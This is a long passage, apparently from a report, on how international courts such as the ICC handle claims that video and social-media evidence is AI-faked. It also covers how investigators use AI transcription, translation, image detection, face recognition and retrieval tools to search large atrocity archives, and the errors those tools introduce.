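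Police sometimes find a video on the suspect's own phone. They can then copy the original file with its metadata and record every step from the seizure onwards. A suspect who calls the video an AI fake also has to suggest how it got onto his phone. He may say it came from a group chat, since people receive many videos that way, so an analyst should check whether the phone recorded the video or only stored it.

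The TRUE project, which ran the mock trial about an airstrike in Yemen, has been building a database of national and international cases that involved user-generated evidence. When Jenkins and colleagues announced the database, they gave no figure for how often parties had contested authenticity. They had seen no use of the liar's dividend in atrocity proceedings by mid-2025, whereas Bienfait thinks challenges to the authenticity of digital evidence have become more common. Both can be right, because a defence lawyer can question a video's source, date or completeness without mentioning AI.

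The age of the evidence probably explains part of this. Most of the footage in the Syrian cases dates from before 2020, when nobody could generate a realistic video from a written sentence. If an archive can prove that it saved a file in 2015, the suspect cannot plausibly blame a model released years later, though he can still allege staging or ordinary editing. Footage from Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza and Iran will increasingly lack this protection. Syrian cases may lose some of it too, because people are still adding material. After President Assad fell in December 2024, a video that supposedly showed underground cells at Saydnaya prison turned out to be AI-generated. Survivors have described torture at the prison, and a lawyer for a former guard could use the fake to cast doubt on genuine footage.

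## Challenges to digital evidence before international courts

When a defence lawyer at the International Criminal Court (ICC) calls a video a deepfake, three professional judges, rather than a jury, decide how much weight to give it. They also decide whether the accused is guilty, and they must give written reasons. According to Dashti, no ICC chamber had decided a fully argued deepfake objection as of August 2026. But judges have recently ruled on simpler objections to videos, Facebook messages and identity papers, and those rulings give some idea of how they would handle a deepfake objection.

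### Submit now, assess later

Article 69(4) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), says that judges may rule on the relevance or admissibility of any item, taking into account what it could prove and whether using it would be unfair. The statute contains nothing like the American Rule 901. The court's rules let judges assess all evidence freely and forbid them to make corroboration a legal requirement for proving a crime. Judges do ask where an item came from. In an earlier ICC case about interference with witnesses, they considered each item's contents, its source or author, the author's role in the events and the reported chain of custody, according to the Asser Institute.

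Article 69(7) is firmer and excludes evidence obtained by violating the Statute or human rights, if the violation casts substantial doubt on the evidence's reliability or if admitting it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings. Dashti points out that this rule rarely fits a deepfake objection, since a prosecutor can obtain a fake video lawfully.

In recent trials, judges have also postponed most decisions on admissibility. They record each item as submitted and decide whether to use it when they write the judgment. In the ICC trial of Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, two militia leaders from the Central African Republic, the record grew to 19,590 documentary items, according to *Evidence in International Criminal Trials* by Hohler (2026), an ICC judge. The prosecution opposed one item, a set of satellite images, because it considered their value as evidence "entirely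 speculative". The judges accepted the images and left the question of their value for the judgment.

This saves time in the courtroom but leaves lawyers uncertain. A party must object when the other side submits an item, so a defence lawyer may challenge a video early in a trial and learn only from the judgment, perhaps years later, whether the judges took the challenge seriously.

Under article 66 the prosecutor must always prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and article 67(1)(i) forbids the court to reverse that burden or to impose "any onus of rebuttal" on the accused. Both provisions concern guilt, but judges have also assigned the burden in disputes over individual items. In a 2021 ruling that Hohler cites, they held that the party offering an item has the burden if someone challenges its admissibility under article 69(4). A party that invokes article 69(7) must show that the conditions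 for exclusion are met.

### Videos from Timbuktu

That ruling came in the case of Al Hassan, who was de facto chief of the Islamic police in Timbuktu, Mali, while armed groups held the city in 2012 and 2013. On 26 June 2024, a majority of the judges convicted him of some of the war crimes and crimes against humanity he was charged with, according to the ICC's *Questions and answers* (2024).

His lawyers had disputed the authenticity and integrity of several of the prosecution's videos, which nobody had formally authenticated. The judges found them reliable all the same. McDermott and colleagues summarise the four reasons:

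- A witness recognised the places where some of the videos were filmed.
- A geolocation expert identified the same likely places.
- Another expert used the metadata to establish when someone had last modified the files.
- Other videos, which had been authenticated, showed similar scenes.

Bellingcat used this kind of corroboration at Minab, and it seems sufficient for footage from 2012. One ICC judge told McDermott and colleagues that whoever filmed on a phone in Timbuktu could not have made a deepfake. The same four reasons would be weaker for a video from 2026. They support the place, the rough date and the type of event, but genuine footage of the right market would still satisfy all four if someone had added a man with a whip.

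The judges gave their reasons in footnote 3,458 of an 822-page judgment (ICC, 2024), where a lawyer preparing the next case could easily miss them.

Even an undisputed video may not answer the main question. Another judge described footage that clearly shows a man being flogged in the Timbuktu market but leaves unclear who is flogging him.

### Facebook messages and forged birth certificates

The judgment of 24 July 2025, which convicted Yekatom and Ngaïssona of war crimes and crimes against humanity, covers digital evidence in much more detail. Irving and Rewald (2025), in *Digital Evidence Before the ICC*, count about 943 items of Facebook evidence and 104 items of call data records, which are phone companies' logs of which numbers were in contact, when, and through which masts. The prosecution relied partly on private Facebook messages to argue that Ngaïssona had coordinated the Anti-Balaka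 militias.

The defence teams challenged the evidence in several ways, with very different results. *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona* (Heinze, 2025) describes most of these disputes.

| Objection | Support offered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Judges should presume that all Facebook messages are misinformation | People often present unreliable information as fact | Rejected; the judges assessed messages case by case |
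| Someone may have tampered with the Facebook data | Assertions only | Rejected as speculative |
| A collection of Yahoo emails is unreliable | Inconsistent formatting, wrong time-stamps and alleged gaps in the chain of custody | Rejected; the errors did not affect the reliability of the whole collection |
| Four supposed child soldiers gave false accounts | Forged or overwritten birth certificates, conflicting family testimony and impossible dates | Accepted; the judges did not rely on the four |

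Irving and Rewald see the first ruling as a stand against the liar's dividend. The ruling had a solid basis, because the data had come from Facebook through official requests, and the judges saw no reason to doubt that they had received what the company supplied. A video that an archivist found on a stranger's account has no comparable record of its origin.

Authentic messages did little to help the prosecution, however. The judges held that a Facebook exchange proves little without a statement or testimony from someone who took part in it or otherwise knows about its contents. Facebook data alone cannot show who wrote a post, an IP address does not prove where the writer was, and call records cannot show who was holding the phone. An accused person may therefore gain more by arguing that the prosecution cannot prove who wrote a message than by claiming that the message is fake. McDermott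 and colleagues cite research by one of them, Hausknecht, which found that parties in national trials for international crimes dispute what an item shows about the accused much more often than whether it is authentic.

In the challenge that eventually succeeded, Yekatom's lawyers asked the judges in December 2023 to exclude evidence about child soldiers, alleging that witnesses and go-betweens had worked together to present false evidence (ICC, *Decision on the Yekatom Defence Request*, 2024). The judges at first refused, partly because they found no link between the prosecution's alleged failings and the way it had obtained the evidence. They also held that only actual knowledge of a fabrication would prevent a prosecutor from relying on it. Heinze disagrees, and thinks indifference to whether evidence is false should be enough in so serious a matter.

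In the judgment, though, the same judges examined each birth certificate and account individually. Some of the four had described taking part in events with commanders who were already dead at the time. The judges refused to base any finding on their evidence, and became more sceptical of a charity's lists of demobilised children that relied on the same paperwork. Judge Chung dissented, calling the inconsistencies minor.

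The defence lost its request to exclude the evidence but then won the argument about its weight. The same could happen to a lawyer with good reasons to call a video fake. The emails show that pointing to specific errors is not always enough, because the errors must cast doubt on the particular point the evidence is meant to prove.

Irving and Rewald hope the judgment will serve as a template because it combines late decisions on admissibility with detailed reasons. Heinze worries about an "evidentiary black box", in which findings on authenticity, reliability and weight are merged and the defence cannot tell which to challenge. Although the detailed reasons will help lawyers in later cases, they came too late to help those in this one. In March 2024 the Ngaïssona Defence (2024) asked the judges to accept a report by its own expert on how to interpret the Facebook conversations. It had to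 decide whether to commission the report without knowing how the judges would treat the messages.

### A suspect gives his name

Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman was convicted on 6 October 2025 of 27 counts over attacks in Darfur, Sudan, in 2003 and 2004. His lawyers disputed that he was "Ali Kushayb", the name by which many witnesses knew the militia leader. The prosecution had a video in which he introduced himself by his full name and that nickname.

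The trial judges rejected the defence's objections to the video in February 2023, and a majority of the appeal judges agreed, as Ibáñez Carranza records in her *Dissenting Opinion*. Hohler lists the trial ruling among her examples of article 69(7), the rule on evidence obtained through a violation. The admissibility dispute was thus about how investigators obtained the video, which would matter just as much if everyone agreed it was genuine.

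The Facebook evidence in the case raised more familiar problems. In its *Defence Final Brief* (2025), the Abd-Al-Rahman Defence argued that the prosecution had neither authenticated the items nor identified the account owners. Earlier, the defence had complained that the prosecution disclosed some Facebook pages late and then asked a witness about them. According to an ICC decision (2023), the defence wanted to appeal on whether late disclosure of publicly available pages could prejudice it. The
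 complaint had merit, because finding out who runs a page may take weeks even when anyone can open it in a minute.

The judges declined to rely on a Facebook expert's evidence because material put to him in cross-examination had not been properly introduced. This procedural mistake has no bearing on whether the material was true.

### A photograph with two versions

The European Court of Human Rights has come closer to a real dispute over whether evidence was faked. In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, Russia objected to the photograph, described earlier, of a Russian soldier. It existed in two versions because the soldier had replaced his profile picture with an edited one.

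In its 2022 decision, the court accepted the explanation for the two versions. Russia had alleged only indications of "potential" fakery in the rest of the picture. The court replied that this "falls quite significantly short of establishing that the photograph has been fabricated", as quoted by McDermott and colleagues.

The result seems right, because the difference had an innocent explanation and Russia offered nothing else. But an ICC judge should be careful about borrowing the wording, which suggests that the objector has to establish a fabrication. Russia was a state answering a complaint, and had far greater means of investigating its own soldier's photograph than anyone else in the case. An accused person at the ICC usually has no laboratory, and article 67(1)(i) protects him from any reversal of the burden of proof or onus of rebuttal.

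### What twelve judges expected

McDermott and colleagues interviewed twelve judges, eleven of whom were then sitting on a court of 18 and one of whom had recently retired. The researchers recruited the judges by email, promised them anonymity, and interviewed most of them in The Hague and four on Zoom. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts separately and compared the themes they found.

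Nine of the twelve judges had heard the term "deepfake". Two of the other three said they first learned of deepfakes from the study's consent form and information sheet. When one of them sounded alarmed, the interviewers explained that it would be rather difficult to make a very convincing deepfake of the kind of video seen in these trials, especially one that could survive expert analysis. This was probably accurate at the time, but it makes that judge's later answers weaker evidence of what judges think unprompted.

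The judges did not expect an unsupported claim that evidence was fake to succeed. One explained that "it's not about all doubt, it's about reasonable doubt", and that a party would need a reasonable basis for saying that someone had tampered with an item. Several compared the problem to assessing witnesses, who have always been able to lie. Four said explicitly that they would have to exclude a deepfake. The court has no specific rule requiring this, but judges could exclude a deepfake because it has no value as evidence.

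Opinions differ on when digital evidence must be proved authentic. One view is that the party relying on an item must always prove it is real and support it with testimony in court. Another is that proof should be required only once there is doubt about the item. The two positions are compatible if judges decide early which items are in dispute, but the practice of leaving the assessment of evidence until the judgment makes that harder.

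Only one of the twelve judges wanted new rules on admissibility. The judges wanted training for themselves and for the lawyers, along with proper databases and experts who could run them. One said that judges are not born knowing how the digital world works. Another thought the ICC would have to become a "high-tech criminal court" and could learn from the UN's investigative mechanism for Syria. The judges kept their requests fairly general and did not list the skills a judge should have before ruling on a disputed video.

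The judges' confidence rested partly on their expectation that lawyers would check their own evidence and challenge the other side's. The last interviews took place in March 2025, and attention has grown since. In March 2026 the court hosted a conference that included a talk on "AI-proofing" its procedure, according to the programme for the European Society of International Law's *Artificial Intelligence and International Criminal Justice* (2026). In a lecture three months later, Hohler mentioned the danger of deepfakes and the need for careful scrutiny. Nobody seems to have repeated the interviews, so it is hard to say whether the judges would still be as confident.

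### Three stages for a deepfake objection

Dashti, a legal scholar at the University of Tehran, has proposed a procedure that ICC judges could adopt without changing the Statute. It is meant to turn the judges' instinct about "a reasonable basis" into steps.

| Stage | Who acts | What they do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The party offering the item | Explains what it is, where it came from and how it was collected and kept, and discloses any known AI edits, credentials or labels | A weak explanation may reduce the item's weight or lead the judges to exclude it |
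| Reasons | The party objecting | Points to something concrete in the item, its history or its context that justifies a closer look | Without a concrete reason there is no special review, but the party can still argue that the item deserves little weight |
| Review | The judges | Choose a response that fits the seriousness of the doubt and the importance of the item | Disclosure, questioning, an expert, a demand for corroboration, less weight or, exceptionally, exclusion |

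The explanation required by the baseline depends on the item's purpose. A recording of a commander ordering a massacre needs far more explanation than a photograph that only sets the scene. A party objecting to an item might point to a missing original, conflicting versions, inconsistent metadata, a visible anomaly or a source known for spreading altered footage. The existence of AI, a missing content credential or an unexplained screenshot of a detector's score is not a sufficient reason to object.

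The stages would be less demanding when the prosecutor is only asking for an arrest warrant, and stricter at trial. Dashti would expect a more specific objection to a satellite image from a known company, with a documented date and processing history, than to an anonymous video.

### An execution video on trial

If Mahmoud Al-Werfalli had lived to stand trial over the 2017 video of twenty people in orange jumpsuits being shot, the prosecutor would have begun with the video's web address, collection date, hash and geolocation, and any witness who knew the place. The prosecutor would also have had to say that it was never clear who had posted some of the videos in the case.

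If the defence objected only that anyone can fake a video of an execution, the judges would not pursue the challenge. They would have a concrete reason to doubt the video if the defence found a second copy online, four seconds longer, in which the commander's face is turned away. The defence would not need a laboratory to find this. The judges could then order the prosecutor to hand over the best available file and the collection notes, and ask an expert to compare the two copies.

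The review might cast doubt on only part of the video. If the expert could not explain the difference, the judges might still accept the video as proof that armed men shot twenty captives, particularly if satellite images showed blood stains or bodies there. They could refuse to use it to identify the man giving the order. Dashti wants judges to state exactly what an objection affects, and in this example the answer might decide whether Al-Werfalli was convicted.

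The procedure would still not expose a staged event, as Dashti acknowledges.

### Does asking for reasons shift the burden?

Requiring an accused person to give reasons for challenging digital evidence seems to conflict with article 67(1)(i) of the Rome Statute, which says he need not rebut anything. Dashti offers four answers to this objection. First, the requirement determines only whether the judges examine the item more closely, and has no bearing on any element of the crime. Second, the accused need only give a reason, which is much less than proof. Third, an accused who cannot give one may still dispute the item's weight, and the prosecutor must still prove guilt. Fourth, the prosecutor must meet the same requirement when challenging the defence's videos.

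Dashti also compares it to rule 79, which requires the defence to tell the prosecutor in advance if it will rely on an alibi. Few would say this forces the accused to prove his innocence. Dashti admits that the comparison is imperfect, because an alibi is a defence while a video is evidence.

These answers are persuasive in principle, but much depends on what the judges do after an objection fails. In a case that rests on one video, the defence might say only that the video could be fake. If the judges accept the video because nobody gave them a reason to doubt it, they in effect punish the accused for not rebutting it. They avoid this if they ask whether the prosecutor's own explanation removes any reasonable doubt that the video is genuine. Readers of the judgment can tell which approach the judges took only if the judges state it.

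The court may already have gone further than Dashti proposes. In Yekatom and Ngaïssona, the judges said that call data records can "generally be presumed reliable", and that a party can rebut this presumption with specific examples of irregularities. This seems a sensible starting point for records that a phone company's computers generate automatically, and the judges did not rely heavily on the records alone. Extending the presumption to videos would be dangerous because no comparable company vouches for them.

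An accused who knows that a video is false because he was in another town can give a concrete reason for disputing it only by revealing where he was. Rule 79 would require him to disclose an alibi anyway if he meant to use it at trial, so the extra burden is small, but he might have preferred to wait until he had seen all the prosecutor's evidence.

### How high is the bar?

In practice, the requirement might stop very few objections. At a mock hearing described in Opinio Juris' *Old Doubts, New Doubts* (2024), the defence wanted to exclude a video of an airstrike in Yemen that investigators had found on Twitter. It argued that the source was unknown, the file was not the original, someone had spliced two videos together and the metadata were missing. It also argued that search algorithms had influenced which video the investigators found.

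The splice is a good reason for a closer look. The other complaints apply to most war footage on social media, yet Dashti counts missing originals and unexplained compression or editing as sufficient reasons too. As the previous section explained, the proposed American Rule 901(c) has the same problem, but the result is harsher because a successful challenge would raise the standard of proof. Under Dashti's plan, the judges could respond to a complaint about a missing original by asking the prosecutor for the collection notes, and inquire no further if the notes explained why it was missing.

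A low threshold for objections at least helps a defence team with little money, which can read metadata, search for other copies and compare them with the prosecutor's version without hiring anyone. Dashti would lower the threshold further if the prosecutor holds the original file or the collection records. Judges should then consider ordering disclosure before they dismiss an objection as too vague, because the defence cannot describe a fault in a file it has never seen.

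### The price of an accusation

In court, as online, calling an item fake is much quicker than showing that it is real. A lawyer could dispute all 943 Facebook items in the Yekatom and Ngaïssona trial in one morning. If each item took two working days to examine thoroughly, one expert working 220 days a year would need more than eight years to examine them all. Requiring lawyers to give reasons for disputing each item would make this tactic far less attractive.

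The same arithmetic limits an honest defence. If it can pay for 30 days of an expert's time, it can have 15 of the 943 items examined, fewer than 2%. It has to guess which 15 matter, and the fake may be among the other 928.

*Digital evidence and fair trial rights at the International Criminal Court* warns that digital evidence may upset "equality of arms", the fair balance between the two sides, because the prosecution is more likely to have the expertise needed to find, analyse and assess it. The Al Hassan case illustrates the prosecution's resources. At its request, SITU Research built a virtual model of Timbuktu that held videos, photographs, 3D data and satellite images, as the firm describes in *Digital evidence platform developed by SITU used at International Criminal Court trial*. The defence could also use the platform in court, but it had not chosen what to build.

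The imbalance between prosecution and defence begins well before trial. McDermott and colleagues note that the groups and apps that collect atrocity footage are meant mainly to help prosecutions. Judges in their study pointed out that the defence can also use such footage, and a genuine video might show that the accused was elsewhere or tried to stop a killing. But an accused person who finds such a video must prove where it came from, as a prosecutor would, with fewer people to help. For this reason, Dashti would judge the defence's baseline explanation by what the defence could reasonably have obtained.

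Some of the remedies cost little. The prosecutor must disclose evidence that may help the accused or weaken the prosecution's case, and must let the defence inspect material that is important to its preparation. Judges can order more evidence themselves. Dashti also wants the court to have access to neutral technical experts, so that one examination could serve both sides. The defence would still need to question the expert's methods and error rates, and may need its own technical adviser to do so.

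### Calls for forensic standards

A disputed video takes less work to examine if someone documented it properly at the start. Quick argues that the ICC has improved its collection of digital evidence much faster than its means of authenticating it. By October 2024, the court's online portal had received 74,803 submissions containing more than 400,000 files. The court's technical protocol requires metadata for each item, but Quick considers these fields mostly useful for managing documents. They record where a file sits in the court's system, but he wants a record of what people have done to it.

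Besides the hashes and logs described earlier, he proposes that the court sort files into originals, documented copies, known edits and platform-compressed versions, and give each a score for how complete its history is. He also thinks courts have tended to trust online investigations based on the reputation of the organisation behind them. Under his standard, a second investigator should be able to repeat the steps of a geolocation or a search and reach the same result, which would help a defence team without a well-known organisation behind it.

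Quick would let judges give a poorly documented item less weight but not exclude it for that reason. Yet he also argues that a video with no metadata and no traceable history is not probative, as article 69(4) requires, because judges cannot tell what it shows, where or when. If that were right, they would have good grounds to exclude it. The Al Hassan videos are a counterexample, since witnesses, experts and other footage supplied much of what a formal authentication would have. Standards of this kind are safer if judges accept both documentation and corroboration as ways to establish a video's origin.

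They could also make Dashti's procedure fairer. A prosecutor who has logged the hash, the source and every edit can produce this log within a day of an objection. The defence can then compare the log with the file and identify a specific fault or drop the objection, without using its 30 days of expert time.

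## AI as a tool for searching and analysing evidence

The ICC's online portal had received more than 400,000 files by October 2024. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need about four years to review them. Investigators therefore use AI to choose which files a person should look at first, and to make speech, foreign text and pictures searchable. These tools do not usually produce the evidence that a court sees, but their mistakes can still affect a verdict if they cause investigators to miss a relevant video.

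### Speech and foreign languages

A transcription program turns a recording into text, usually with the time of each sentence. A translation program can then put the text into the investigator's language. The investigator can search thousands of hours of speech for the name of a village or commander before anyone has listened to it.

For *None Can Run Away*, a report on atrocities in Burkina Faso, Human Rights Watch used its software to transcribe and analyse 36,243 videos from the state broadcaster's YouTube channel and 2,476 posts from ChirpWire, a social network used by the Al-Qaeda-linked armed group JNIM. The material dated from September 2022 to April 2025. The software built a database of combat operations, unit locations, names and changes of rank, which researchers used to work out parts of the military hierarchy and corroborate witness accounts.

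Suppose a survivor says that men from a certain battalion killed her neighbours in December. If state television showed a colonel taking command of that battalion in October, investigators have a lead on who was responsible for those men. Bystanders' footage rarely provides this kind of linkage evidence. The digital investigations team has only eight people, according to The Independent's *The small team taking on war criminals with a laptop* (2026), so it could hardly have watched everything. In addition to using the database, researchers interviewed 450 people, and the research group Security Force Monitor helped establish the chain of command, mostly from laws, decrees and other official sources.

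UN investigators use similar tools. By 2021, the UN's investigative mechanism for Syria was grading machine translations to decide which documents needed a human translator, as IIIM (2021) describes. It also used software to identify the language of audio files and transcribe speech. IIMM (2026), which covers the year to June 2026, reports that the mechanism for Myanmar uses AI-supported tools to translate Burmese into English.

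Slang can cause a search to miss evidence even when the translation is literally correct. Russian soldiers call the dead "two-hundreds", after a military code for transporting bodies. An investigator who searches translated phone calls for "dead" or "killed" would miss a man reporting five two-hundreds. Machine translation can also get the meaning completely wrong. In 2018 Reuters journalists found a Burmese post on Facebook that called for the killing of all "kalars", a slur often used for the Rohingya. Facebook automatically translated it as saying that there shouldn't be a rainbow in Myanmar. Translation models have improved greatly since then, but they are still likely to be weaker in dialects that people rarely write down.

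Transcription programs can also invent speech. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that about 1% of transcripts from OpenAI's Whisper contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. This happened more often when recordings had long stretches without speech. Phone videos of attacks have many such stretches, in which only wind, engines and gunfire are heard. Newer programs may invent less, but a single invented sentence could make a frightened bystander appear to be giving an order.

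Someone fluent in the dialect should therefore listen to the original audio of any passage that goes into a case file, to catch invented or mistranslated words. This checks only the recordings that the search found, so the same person also has to listen to a random sample of the recordings it did not return to learn what it missed.

### Grouping copies

Software can group copies of a video by their perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the video is re-encoded, whereas the hashes described earlier change completely. In one common version, the software shrinks a frame to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than its neighbour to the right. That gives 64 yes-or-no answers. Two copies of the same frame might differ in three of them, while two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32.

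The software searches the whole archive and groups probable copies. An analyst can then watch one version instead of forty, and look through the group for the earliest or longest upload. A small edit also changes very few squares, so the software would probably group a Russian flag video with the genuine drone footage it was made from. An analyst who compares the two will spot the added soldier, but an archive that keeps only one file from each group may throw away the genuine one.

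### Labels on photographs of the dead

GIJN's *The Damascus Dossier* describes how technicians at the Data and Research Center, which builds search tools for journalists, handled about 100,000 leaked photographs, many of them duplicates. Syrian officials had photographed people the government tortured and killed, adding white labels with the victim's number, the responsible unit and sometimes a place. Journalists needed the text on the labels, but nobody wanted to look at every picture to get it.

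The technicians divided the job into steps:

1. A script read the date and camera model from each file's metadata, and further dates from the names of the folders.
2. A second program searched the picture for a white rectangle and cut it out.
3. Text recognition software read the Arabic on the label.
4. Journalists checked the text on a web page and corrected it. The page showed only the label unless they chose to open the full photograph.

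Only the text recognition relied on a trained AI model. The rectangle finder used fixed rules about brightness and shape, and at first it missed labels that contained a lot of text. The text recognition had a less obvious fault. It changed unclear characters to form real words, which garbled victims' numbers. If nobody had noticed, a family might have received the wrong victim's record. Results improved greatly when the technicians switched this correction off.

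The finished database took up only a few megabytes. ICIJ's *Inside the Damascus Dossier* reports that the wider leak held more than 134,000 records, including 33,000 photographs of more than 10,200 bodies.

### Weapons and badges

An object detector draws a box around anything in a picture or video frame that resembles what its developers trained it to find, and gives each box a score. The IIMM runs one across more than 5 million photos and videos to find particular weapons and insignia. An analyst investigating one army division can go straight to frames that may show its badge. The system also identifies graphic images, which helps protect staff from trauma.

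Developers usually need hundreds or thousands of labelled pictures to train a detector. For a rare munition there may be only a few dozen, many of them blurred. Some developers add synthetic images, which they make by building an accurate 3D model of the munition and having software render it thousands of times, on gravel or in long grass, clean or rusted, whole or half buried. The software also records the munition's position in each scene, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

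In 2019, Forensic Architecture used rendered images to train a detector for the Triple-Chaser, an American-made tear gas grenade. VFRAME, a project by the researcher Adam Harvey, has used the same approach for cluster munitions and has worked with the archive group Mnemonic. VFRAME has also photographed 3D-printed replicas, which are safer to handle than real munitions.

Synthetic images used to train a munitions detector are not evidence of any attack. An archive should store them separately, because a convincing picture of a cluster bomb in a street could otherwise end up among the evidence. Developers also have to test the detector on real photographs that they did not use in training, since a model that performs well on rendered images may fail on real ones. When the detector flags a frame, an arms expert should examine it, because a piece of drainpipe can look much like part of a rocket.

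### Faces

Face recognition software converts a face into a list of numbers, compares that list with those for a collection of known faces, and ranks the closest matches. If an investigator searches 500,000 photographs from social media for a killer, and the software wrongly matches one stranger in 100,000, the search will return about five innocent people, whether or not the killer is in the collection.

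The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2019 that many face recognition algorithms wrongly matched pairs of African American or Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as pairs of white faces. At ten times the error rate, a search that would have returned about 5 innocent people would return about 50. Some newer algorithms do much better, so investigators need error rates for the version they are using, measured on people like those in the footage.

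Investigators should treat a facial recognition match as a lead and look for evidence that does not depend on the face, such as a unit record or a phone's location. A witness who has seen the match can no longer confirm it independently. If investigators want a survivor to identify the suspect, they should ask before showing anyone the match, and include the suspect's picture among others.

### Asking an archive a question

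Nicholas Koumjian, head of the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar, told Swissinfo in *How digital evidence is reshaping UN investigations in Myanmar* that AI would let investigators type a request such as "Show me all the evidence that mentions this person". His staff have millions of items, some of them 300 pages long.

These systems usually split the documents into short passages and convert each into numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When someone asks a question, the software retrieves the passages closest to it in meaning, perhaps 20, and a language model writes an answer based on them.

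The word "all" makes Koumjian's example difficult. If 300 passages mention the man and the software retrieves 20, the answer leaves out 280 but may still seem complete. The software may also miss documents that spell his name differently, or treat two men with the same name as one. An ordinary index of names and their variant spellings is better for finding every mention. The language model is more useful for suggesting where to look, provided it links each statement to a passage. An analyst should then read the passage, because it may not support the model's claim.

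### The moved graves in Syria

After President Assad fell, Reuters reporters photographed tens of thousands of documents from his security forces. Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026) describes how the journalist Allison Martell built AI tools to translate and index the photographed documents, so that reporters could search the English text for a place, a unit or a name.

Reuters (2025) found that Assad's government had spent two years secretly trucking thousands of bodies from a mass grave at Qutayfah, near Damascus, to a new one in the desert outside Dhumair. The finding was based on the documents, interviews with 13 people with direct knowledge of the operation, and analysis of hundreds of satellite images of the two sites.

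The reporters then looked for physical evidence. Ryan McNeill of Reuters contacted a soil scientist in August 2025, according to the James Hutton Institute's *How the Hutton’s Centre for Forensic Soil Science contributed to the identification* (2025). The forensic geologists compared the soil at the graves using two large composites of thousands of drone photographs. Their analysis supported the finding, though Reuters' *Forensic evidence points to Assad government’s secret transfer of bodies across Syria* (2025) says that only samples from the ground would confirm it scientifically. Nobody yet knows how many people are buried at Dhumair. Syrian authorities have opened a criminal investigation, and exhumations are expected to begin in 2027, according to Reuters' *Assad-era mass grave revealed, criminal investigation opens*.

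The AI search mattered because few newsrooms could have paid people to translate every page. Its errors did limited damage because a mistranslated order would have conflicted with evidence from drivers and satellite images. McNeill has warned other journalists that they will miss mistakes in their code unless they can justify every decision in it.

### Reading satellite images

An analyst gives the software satellite images of one place from different dates. The software marks what has changed, such as burnt roofs or freshly turned earth, and the analyst checks each mark against the original images. McNeill has shown how machine learning can process decades of such images in minutes, according to Briefly's *We're not going to do a chatbot anytime soon*. People still do some of this work by hand, as Reuters did when it assembled its own database of cemetery images from Darfur.

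Pixel size limits what any model can find in a satellite image. In the sharpest free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, each pixel covers ten metres by ten metres, so a single grave is too small to make out, though a long trench would show. In the best commercial images, with pixels of about 30 centimetres, a two-metre grave is six or seven pixels long.

A model trained on satellite images of one region may mistake fields burned by farmers or trenches dug by builders in another region for signs of an attack. Analysts therefore need to compare the images with those from the same season in earlier years and look for corroborating evidence on the ground.

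### What a search leaves behind

Suppose investigators hold one million files, of which 2,000 are relevant to a massacre. An AI tool flags 9,000 files for people to read, and 1,800 of those are relevant.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 7,200 | 9,000 |
| Discarded | 200 | 990,800 | 991,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

The tool found 90% of the relevant files (its recall), but only 20% of the files it flagged were relevant (its precision). The low precision matters little because an analyst reading one file a minute can get through the 9,000 flagged files in about a month, while reading all one million would take around ten years.

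The 200 missed files are a bigger worry, and they are hard to detect. Real investigators do not know that there are 200. Suppose they take a random sample of 3,000 discarded files and read them all. The number of relevant files they should expect to find is

$$3{,}000 \times \frac{200}{991{,}000} \approx 0.6$$

The chance that they find none of the 200 is about 55%. Finding nothing relevant in 3,000 discarded files would show, with 95% confidence, only that the tool missed fewer than about 990 relevant files, so its recall could be as low as 65%. If they reported only that they had checked 3,000 discarded files and found nothing relevant, readers might take this as proof that the search was complete. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 200, they would have to read roughly 14,800 discarded files.

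Sampling the discarded files that came closest to being flagged is more efficient. If half of the 200 relevant files are among the 10,000 highest-scoring rejects, a random 3,000 of those rejects should contain about 30. But this sample would miss relevant files with very low scores, so investigators should also sample the rest.

A search like this may still be the best option. People miss things too, and without the tool they might read 9,000 files chosen by keyword or guesswork. The danger is treating the other 991,000 files as if somebody had read them.

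### Files that help the accused

A search tool can find most of the relevant material in a collection but miss much of the exculpatory material, meaning anything that may clear the accused or reduce his guilt. Prosecutors usually search for evidence of the crime, so they might give the tool the accused commander's name and examples of soldiers and shootings. A video that places him at a wedding in another city might show his face but none of these things, and an order to feed prisoners may not mention the massacre, so the tool could miss both.

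Suppose the tool finds 1,800 of the 2,000 relevant files, but only 20 of the 40 that help the accused. Its recall is 90% overall but 50% for the files that help the accused. The random check would almost certainly not reveal this, because a sample of 3,000 discarded files has only about a 6% chance of including any of the 20 missing ones.

Article 67(2) of the Rome Statute requires the prosecutor to disclose such material if he or she "believes" it helps the accused. A prosecutor cannot form that belief about a file nobody has opened, and so could, in good faith, leave the wedding video among the discarded files for the whole trial.

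The best protection against missing exculpatory evidence is to search for it separately. Investigators can look for evidence that the accused was elsewhere, that other units were at the scene, or that orders forbade the killing. They can also test the tool by adding copies of known exculpatory files to a trial collection and counting how many it finds. Defence lawyers will think of explanations that the prosecution has not considered, so they need a way to have their own searches run.

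### The ICC's platform and its suppliers

The ICC prosecutor's AI tools are part of Project Harmony, an overhaul of the office's evidence platform that the office announced in February 2023 (McIntyre and Vialle, 2023, *The Use of AI at the ICC*). People submit files through its portal, OTPLink, either anonymously or with a verified account. The project also includes OTP eVault and OTP eDiscovery (Dalar Baysal, 2025, *‘Making the office a global technological leader’*).

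The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *ICC Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC announces launch of advanced evidence submission* says that AI and machine learning significantly reduce the time needed to review submissions, and that OTPLink, the office's evidence submission platform, keeps a tamper-proof record of how the office collects and handles each item. The European Union gave the office €7.25 million for work that includes automatic transcription of video, according to EU Neighbours East. The office does not seem to have published how much time the tools save or how many relevant files they miss. Without knowing how many files are missed, outsiders cannot tell whether faster review has disadvantaged the defence.

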